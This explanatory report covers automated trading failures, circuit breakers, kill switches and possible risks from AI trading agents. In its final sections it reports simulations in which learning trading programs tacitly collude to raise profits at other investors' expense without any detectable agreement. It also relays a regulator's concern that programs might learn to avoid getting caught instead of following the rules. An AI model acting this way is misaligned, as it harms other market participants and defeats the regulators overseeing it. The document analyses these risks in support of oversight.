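In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers attributed the turmoil to overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, according to *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on Kirilenko's early findings. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) offers some support for this view. It simulated a market and counted every fall of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes. These crashes occurred only when the market included high-frequency traders. This shows that such traders can cause a flash crash. But the simulated traders followed their designers' assumptions about how fast traders behave, so the simulation doesn't establish whether real ones caused the crash of 6 May.

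Kirilenko and colleagues had records of the actual trades, labelled by account. Of more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which did about 29% of the day's trading. They compared changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second, during the crash and over the three days before it. They found no significant change in the fast traders' overall pattern as prices fell. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the pause, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy, and the fast traders, who had no obligation to take on the difference, did not do so.

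If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, there was no malfunction to repair. As in Wiener's bottle factory, each program carried out its instructions, and the harm came from their combination. The fast traders still contributed to that harm by selling about 2,000 contracts just when buyers were scarcest. The study doesn't independently confirm the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report had drawn on an early version of the study.

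In April 2015, the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who did not appear in the official account of the crash. He traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house. He practised spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they can trade, in his case to create a false impression of selling pressure. On 6 May his program kept from $170 million to more than $200 million of sell orders in the book, 20 to 29% of all sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program changed them more than 81,000 times, mostly to keep them a few steps away from the current price. They disappeared from the book at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

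Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the complete order book to the millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They found that order imbalances that far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. Like the regulators in 2010, they attributed the crash to one very large, badly executed sale in an unsettled market. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to Sarao's orders, and noted that if a trader of his size could bring down the market, the market was alarmingly fragile.

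Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book that day. An admission made in a settlement is weak evidence of what moved prices, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance, not causing the crash. He also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, according to a CFTC release (2016), but only one of those days is known for a crash. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them catch others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

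The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in the leading S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started almost at once. Traders may have stepped back because they could not trust the data, then returned when they could see which prices were stale. The researchers call this idea preliminary. The labels also appeared just after the five-second pause, so the effects of the two cannot be tested separately.

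### The brakes that regulators added

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told the Senate that she and the exchanges were working on a rule to pause trading in a single share if its price moved too far. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The first pause came within days, when mistaken trades doubled the Washington Post Company's share price and triggered the rule, which acted only after such trades had gone through.

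In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the single-stock circuit breakers with a rule called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes, so orders can't move to another exchange as they did with Accenture. The SEC had already banned stub quotes and set clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel, something firms' staff had been trying to guess on 6 May.

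The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not halt trading in 2010, because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index and the Dow fell about 9%. Since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. The 2010 crash would have triggered this rule. A 13% fall brings a second pause, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next morning.

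### How the brakes have worked

Trading pauses for shares do not protect other markets. On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no obvious cause. This was a huge move for one of the world's largest and safest markets. The yield recovered without a trading pause, so the recovery that followed the pause in 2010 does not prove that the pause caused it.

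The single-share brakes were tested most severely on 24 August 2015, when worries about China sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares inside it. With many of those shares halted or not yet open, they could not do this, so they pulled back, and some funds fell by 30% or more, far more than the shares they held. The funds then hit their own limits and halted too, some repeatedly. The pauses protected individual securities but removed information that people needed to price others. The exchanges later tightened the rules for reopening, so that trading elsewhere waits for the exchange on which a share is listed.

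Something similar may have happened to the pound on 7 October 2016, when it fell about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly recovered much of the loss. CME paused trading in its sterling futures, but the much larger currency market had no equivalent mechanism. Central bankers who reviewed the episode thought the pause might have worsened the fall, because some banks relied on the futures price to set their own and stopped quoting when it disappeared.

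The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Trading reopened in an orderly way each time. The S&P 500 still closed at least 5% down on all four days, and 12% down on the 16th. These losses did not mean the halts had failed, because investors were reacting to real news that a 15-minute pause could not change. An industry working group concluded the following year that the halts had worked as intended, although the group included the exchanges that run them.

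China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced one that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The two limits were so close together that once the first pause ended, investors rushed to sell before the second limit locked them in. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that week.

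In the US, the SEC made the price bands for single shares permanent in 2019 and the market-wide circuit breaker permanent in 2022. They are still the main brakes on US share trading in 2026, but they were designed for a trading day that runs from 9:30 to 4:00, and exchanges are moving towards much longer hours. Nasdaq applied in December 2025 to trade for 23 hours a day on weekdays. If prices fell suddenly at three in the morning, there would be fewer buyers and fewer people supervising the market.

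### A market without common brakes

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices, already falling, dropped steeply. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the holding before that happens. The sale lowers the price a little, which triggers the sale of the next borrower's holding.

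In about a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such bets, held by some 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some exchanges also forcibly closed profitable bets because the losers' money could not cover the winnings, so careful traders lost positions they held as insurance. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere.

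A pause across all exchanges would have given people time to add money or look for bargains. But the lack of a pause explains only part of the difference from the stock market, because crypto traders borrow far more heavily than most shareholders and the tariff news was real. A pause on just one exchange might have done little good, because traders would have moved their orders to another.

### People or a second machine

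No official stopped the fall of the E-mini in 2010. If anything outside the market did, it was another program, which paused trading for five seconds. In that sense people handed control to a second machine, because five seconds is too short for a person to find out what is happening, let alone decide what to do.

People kept more control over the circuit breaker than over the selling program. A circuit breaker follows a short public rule that officials can test against past crashes and change afterwards, as Chinese officials did within days. It also does nothing but pause trading. A needless pause usually delays traders by a few minutes, whereas a program that sells $4.1 billion of futures at the wrong moment can cost other people their savings. The 15-minute market-wide halt, unlike the five-second one, is also long enough for people to check their data, call one another and decide whether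 to buy.

On 6 May many firms' own programs stopped, as designed, and handed the decision back to staff. The staff then had time to think, but they didn't know what was going on, so they sensibly withdrew. This made each firm safer but left the market with fewer buyers. The exchanges could at least cancel the worst trades that evening, whereas nobody would be able to undo the damage from a "flash war" between automated weapons.

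People have therefore regained control over how far prices can move before trading stops, but not over what the programs do until then. Proposals to halt AI agents in a similar way must also settle what to measure, since most of what an agent does has no price. Even in the stock market, a price limit can fail to stop a program that is ruining its own firm through thousands of small trades, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

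## Trading errors at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. Staff failed to catch the error, which cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong box and unknowingly tried to sell $444 billion of European shares. Automated controls stopped most of the sale, but not all of it.

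### An old function on one server

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere in the router and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept trading after an order was complete if anyone had switched it on.

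In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that was due to begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same on-off setting. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. No second person checked the work, and Knight did not require it. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

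Knight had a warning before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

After the opening, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after each customer's order had been filled. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all trading and the price moved by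 more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Market-wide circuit breakers did little to help because they respond to a fall in the whole index, and Knight was buying and selling in similar amounts.

### Forty-five minutes of looking for the fault

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no alert and could not stop the router. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

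Knight relied mainly on its technology team, who searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The code was an obvious possible cause, as it had come into use that morning, but removing it made the problem worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg too. The technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and the SEC concluded that they had needed it.

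Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or just over $10 million a minute. By the timing rule, in which harm is the rate of loss multiplied by the response time, stopping the router after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million. These figures are rough because the trading did not run at a steady rate and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

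Knight's staff spent most of the response time working out what to do. They could see early on that something was wrong, but they tried to repair the router while it was running. It would have been better to shut it down first and look for the cause afterwards. An automatic stop would have been even quicker, since at the average rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

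Knight had also made a less costly mistake in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote prices in the real market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems might send mistaken orders. By the time the SEC (2013) fined it $12 million for the 2012 failure, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

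### The wrong box

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index, not as a sum in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

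The trader checked the total, but the program displayed the wrong one. It could not get the index's price from its usual source, so it used minus one instead. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of them with one click. One of these showed only that the program could not find the basket's total value because market data was missing. A final window showed the value of the remaining basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

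This was careless, but habit probably contributed. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large British banks, describes a smaller error on the same desk in 2020. The trader involved in that error said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. Such frequent warnings encourage approval fatigue.

| What happened to the order | Value |
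|---|---|
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused, because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended, after selling began | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million. The regulators say only that the fall "coincided" with the sales, but the sales very likely contributed to it.

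The people monitoring the system did worse than the automatic limits. Within six seconds, their screen showed 284 alerts about oversized orders. The team that normally dealt with such alerts was on leave, and the staff covering for them did not pass the alerts on. They were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team missed nearly all the alerts it should have received because its software filtered them out, and it sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the order had gone. The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking a colleague's work, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. By then the selling had lasted almost 14 minutes.

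The trader could still cancel the unsold part of the order because the selling program was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. At its average pace so far, about $100 million a minute, the program would have needed roughly four more hours to sell the remaining $24.6 billion.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. London's limit for each stock was $2 billion, more than 30 times what the trader had meant to sell in total. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the basket limit, cut the limit for each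 stock to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold.

The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after discounts for settling. The PRA had been criticising the bank's controls since 2018. The PRA's fine was the first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA on the case.

### Limits before a trade and switches after it

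A pre-trade limit is an automatic check that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. It might reject an order that is too large, is too far from the market price, duplicates an earlier one or would commit more money than the firm can afford. In the US, the market access rule requires these limits of any broker that trades directly on an exchange. The SEC set out the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), six months after the flash crash. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

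The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm satisfied it, after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule required something different.

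The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule applies whether a trader types an order or a computer generates it, and that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system is used to carry out the trade. The rule does not apply to futures, so it would not have covered the $4.1 billion sale of E-minis in 2010.

Even a well-designed limit has to allow genuine large trades, so people still have to catch mistakes that fall below it. New York's $4 billion limit would have blocked the $444 billion basket but allowed a mistaken order for $3 billion, about twice what Citigroup actually sold.

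Kill switches are for mistakes that get past the limits. Under EU rules that Britain has kept, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately. The same article, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires the firm to know which program, trader, desk or client is behind each order, something Knight's staff could not quickly work out. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lets firms use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw every order.

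Cancelling outstanding orders would not have stopped the trading at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones until somebody disconnected it. A kill switch also depends on staff realising that their own firm is at fault. Citigroup's monitoring staff were looking for an outside cause of the fall, so they had no reason to use one.

The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill switch that can cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

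An outside check had already helped Citigroup in May 2021, when it had a fault much like the one at Knight, a far smaller firm, nearly nine years earlier. According to the PRA, Citigroup's software began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. A bug had disabled the control on duplicate orders four months earlier, so the bank's own monitors received no alert. The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 2:45, after the software had sent more than a million.

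### What inspectors still find

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, inspects firms for compliance with the market access rule. In its findings for 2017, *Market Access Controls*, FINRA reported that some firms fell short in setting financial limits, monitoring their total exposure and tailoring their checks for erroneous orders. Its list for 2026, in *Market Access Rule*, is similar. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, exempt certain types of order from checks or rely on outside companies' tools without understanding them. Some also lack adequate procedures for restoring a limit after a temporary change, which was one of the problems at Citigroup. FINRA does not say how many firms have each problem, so the lists cannot show whether compliance has improved.

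The British evidence on the limits themselves is more encouraging. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. At some, however, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, or compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions. The regulator required formal assurances of progress from two of the ten, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The sample was small and did not include banks like Citigroup.

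The FCA gave banks a new warning in November 2026. Its *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) puts algorithmic trading controls first on its list of areas for improving resilience. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator had found failures that led to "undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions". Both problems had also occurred at Knight and Citigroup.

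### Faster, but not more intelligent

The machines in both cases surpassed people in speed and in the number of orders they could handle, but not in intelligence. Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete, which a clerk could have done by hand. Citigroup's software valued a share index at minus one. Knight's staff were clever enough to see that 212 orders should not produce 4 million trades, but they needed a screen that made this plain and instructions to disconnect the router when it happened.

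Knight's staff struggled to understand their own software because it contained years of leftover code, not because it reasoned better than they did. The cases support Wiener's fear of machines that act faster than people can correct them, but they provide almost no evidence about machines that reason better than people.

The Knight Capital and Citigroup cases also make control look easier than it might be in other fields, because a trading firm can define many errors in advance as orders for too many shares or too much money, and a very simple program can then block those orders.

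## AI agents in trading and the case for a market-wide off switch

AI agents could disrupt a market even if every order was a sensible size and followed its owner's instructions. Many agents might sell at the same moment, or a few might learn to compete less hard with one another, and one firm's limits would not prevent either. As of late 2026, both dangers are still mostly forecasts because few firms let AI trade freely.

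### What AI does in finance

In a global survey by the University of Cambridge, 52% of financial firms reported using AI agents, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Many were only trying them out. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of survey findings, puts the share of firms that had moved beyond pilot projects at about 21%. The summary suggests these were mostly financial technology companies whose products had regulatory rules and risk limits built in.

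In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 80% of responding firms used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Another 22% reported agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The figures add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

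Trading firms seem to be cautious. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' forum in June that they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). Two years earlier, her colleague Jonathan Hall understood that firms were using neural networks to look for trading signals, then writing those signals into conventional programs that were easier to predict.

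Private investors may be moving faster. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. However, asking a chatbot about a share is different from letting it trade, and some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

### From written rules to learned ones

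The program that sold E-minis on 6 May 2010 followed an instruction to sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume. Anyone who read that instruction could have worked out what the program would do if volume suddenly jumped, but nobody seems to have done so.

A neural network turns inputs, such as recent prices, into an output, such as an order, through layers of calculations whose settings come from training. In supervised learning, training adjusts the settings until the network's predictions match past data. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a score such as its profit, and adjusts to score higher. The firm chooses the data and the score, but nobody writes the resulting trading rule, so there is no line of code to read for it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion settings.

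In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) described two ways this could go wrong. The first is that a network can fail abruptly. Researchers had shown that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make image software identify a panda as a gibbon with great confidence. Hall wondered whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A supervisor would struggle to tell whether the network had made an error or found something important in the prices.

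The other problem is that a network can succeed at the wrong goal. Firms reward traders for profit, and regulators hope that competition for profit will produce fair prices and a stable market. A program trained only on profit might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so trade in ways that make a shock worse. It would have no chance to do this on an ordinary day, so its owners might not find out until a shock came.

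Both problems concern judgement more than speed, so pausing the program may not help its supervisor. She can at least limit the size of its trades, because a cap on orders works the same way no matter how the program chose them.

### How the Bank of England's view changed

Hall sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, but he gave the 2024 speech in a personal capacity. He presented it as a thought experiment about future trading programs and said he was not seeing these risks in the market. He recommended extensive testing, strict loss limits, and human oversight that included a kill switch.

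In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed a risk. The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, saying the Bank was running simulations and would test for herding among trading agents, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

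Breeden went further in June, saying that AI capabilities had surprised the Bank that spring, that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Her view is compatible with Hall's call for human oversight, because a person can supervise a program without approving each trade. But it means that a senior regulator no longer expects such approval to be the main safeguard.

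Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank's half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* followed on 26 November and stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents (Bank of England, 2026). The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter, but it wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority.

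The Bank's assessment of the present has therefore changed less than its tone suggests. In both 2025 and 2026, it thought AI agents were not yet doing much of the most important trading. It now expects them to take on that trading sooner and is less confident that existing rules will be enough.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, opened a consultation on 12 sound practices for adopting AI. They cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These are sensible precautions for a single firm, but even a thoroughly tested agent could sell at the same moment as every other firm's.

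### When similar agents sell together

Traders can herd, or act alike, without copying one another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that AI agents drawing on similar models and overlapping data may independently settle on the same strategy. Human traders can also herd unintentionally, although the paper calls their correlated behaviour "always intentional". In October 1987 many US institutions used portfolio insurance, a technique that sold shares as prices fell, and their combined selling unintentionally deepened the crash.

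Kohli built a simulation to test what would happen if AI agents managed many people's savings. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, chooses how much of each to hold, checks the risk and trades. The simulation draws its underlying share returns from real data for 1990 to 2022, then adds the price changes that the agents' trades would cause. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market. The leading AI provider serves 80.5% of clients, matching one chatbot's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

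The simulation also assumes that half the agents follow a volatility target, a rule that cuts a client's holdings when prices swing more widely. If a client has $60,000 in shares and measured volatility rises to twice the target, the agent sells half, or $30,000. If a million agents use the same measure and formula, they all sell on the same day. Their selling makes prices swing further, which may trigger more sales. In addition, 30% of the simulated agents halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

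Kohli first calculated how many independent opinions such a market would contain. For a very large number of clients,

effective number of investors = 1 ÷ average correlation between two clients' views

average correlation = (1 − p) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here p is the part of an agent's view that is specific to the client (0.4), c is the part of the models' views that all providers share (0.48), and H is the concentration of providers, measured as the sum of their squared market shares (0.66). The average correlation is 0.49, so millions of clients would have only about two independent views among them. Dividing the clients evenly among countless providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different providers' models tend to produce similar views.

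In the simulation, the agents' shared opinions caused crowding in particular shares but not market-wide crashes, because an agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it. The risk rules caused selling across the whole market, because they required agents to sell everything at once. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 1.4%, or at least 2.2% when they held 15% of the market.

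| Change tested by Kohli | Effect on the worst falls that agents caused |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | Almost none |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' combined trading | 35% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The number of providers did matter when one of them made a mistake. False bad news caused a fall of about 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, and 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. When the same news reached every provider's agents, the number of providers made no difference.

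Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 fall in these shares from about 40% to 48%. In 2008 they raised the lowest point slightly, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the bottom. Such agents therefore seem most dangerous in a sudden crash, when there is no time for early selling to help.

All these results come from simulation and depend heavily on its assumptions. The agents follow simple rules, with views made to resemble one another as much as language models' views were measured to, so they cannot read an alarming headline and decide that all shares look bad. Real agents might, and shared models would then matter more than Kohli found. The simulation also moves one day at a time, so it cannot reproduce a crash lasting minutes, and it leaves out clever traders who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them.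 The more dependable lesson is that a sensible rule for one client can be dangerous when millions share it, as the 1987 crash also suggests.

### The case that AI could steady markets

AI agents might instead herd less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a test originally run on financial professionals. In such tests, each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. A participant who ignores the clue and follows the crowd helps start a cascade, in which later participants learn nothing new from the choices they see.

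The models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Cascades affected 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the people's. This is evidence that language models do not naturally follow the crowd, but it comes from a laboratory game and depends on the clues being different. If a thousand agents read the same news feed and interpret it with the same model, they can all sell even when each follows its own judgement.

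A varied population of agents would be more useful. Some might trade over minutes and others over years, with different data and different limits on losses. If the short-term agents rushed to sell, the long-term ones could buy at the lower prices. A long-term program with spare cash would have helped on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when Accenture shares sold for a cent. It could also watch the market overnight, when few people want to.

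Hall thought it quite possible that AI would make markets more varied at first, then less so, because investors move money towards whatever performs best. Once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model, it becomes hard to raise money for a different one, even if the difference would help everybody in a crisis. He had begun his career in the 1990s, when banks and funds were hiring mathematicians to copy the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders. The fund nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

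Kohli's results suggest that regulators should care about variety in risk rules at least as much as variety in models. Giving clients different settings halved the worst falls without measurably reducing their returns. It would also be easier than persuading investors to put money into a second-best model.

### Collusion without an agreement

Herding makes traders compete to get out of a market, whereas in tacit collusion they compete less hard, without agreeing to, and all profit from it.

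Suppose two trading programs both have information that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy slowly, the price rises slowly and each makes $10 a day. If one buys aggressively, it makes $15 that day and the other makes $2. If both buy aggressively, the price jumps to the share's true value and each makes only $6. Over a single day, a program makes more by buying aggressively, whatever the other does. But if the other retaliates by buying aggressively on later days, the first program makes $4 a day less than if both had kept buying slowly. Two days of retaliation therefore cost it $8, more than the $5 it gained.

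Human traders could reason this out, and competition law tries to stop them from agreeing to act on it. A program can arrive at the same behaviour by trying different amounts, tracking the profits that follow, and gradually favouring the amounts that have been most profitable.

The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether this would happen in a simulated market. They used a standard model in which informed traders hide among people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, while a market maker sets prices from the total flow of orders. They replaced the informed traders with reinforcement-learning programs that could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. According to Hall's 2024 description of the study, the programs' profits came close to those of a full cartel in some conditions.

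The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, each program could infer from prices what the others were doing. It learned to trade gently while prices behaved as expected, and aggressively after a price move that suggested another program had stopped trading gently. This works much like the retaliation in the example.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for retaliation to work, but the programs still earned unusually high profits because they had learned to be too cautious. An aggressive trade sometimes loses heavily through bad luck, and a program that gives up on such trades after a heavy loss may never learn that they are profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all benefit, even if none of them is sophisticated.

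Other investors lose money as a result. In the simulations, prices contained less information and it became harder to trade without moving them. A pension fund would get slightly worse prices every day, with no crash to draw attention to the problem. An investigator would find no messages between the firms, and each program's trades would look prudent.

This evidence also comes only from simulation. Learning programs need many rounds in fairly stable conditions to find such strategies, whereas real markets keep changing. A new trader could also trade aggressively and take the profits left by the less aggressive programs. Collusion therefore seems most likely in small markets with a few similar traders, and much less likely in shares that thousands of people trade.

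Hall suggested training the trading programs on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they follow the rules or have merely learned to avoid getting caught. The training is easier than the testing. The proposal also won't help with the overcautious programs unless the rule book forbids firms from trading too cautiously, which would be an odd rule for a regulator to impose.

### What a market-wide switch would turn off

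In her June speech, Breeden suggested that researchers explore circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulated markets with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

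A market-wide off switch could work in several quite different ways. The simplest would stop all trading, as existing circuit breakers do after a large fall in prices. A narrower one would block orders from AI agents and let people keep trading. Exchanges would then need a reliable label on every order, and firms would have an incentive to mislabel their agents' orders. A third would cut off an AI model that many firms use, although this might also disable their customer service and fraud checks.

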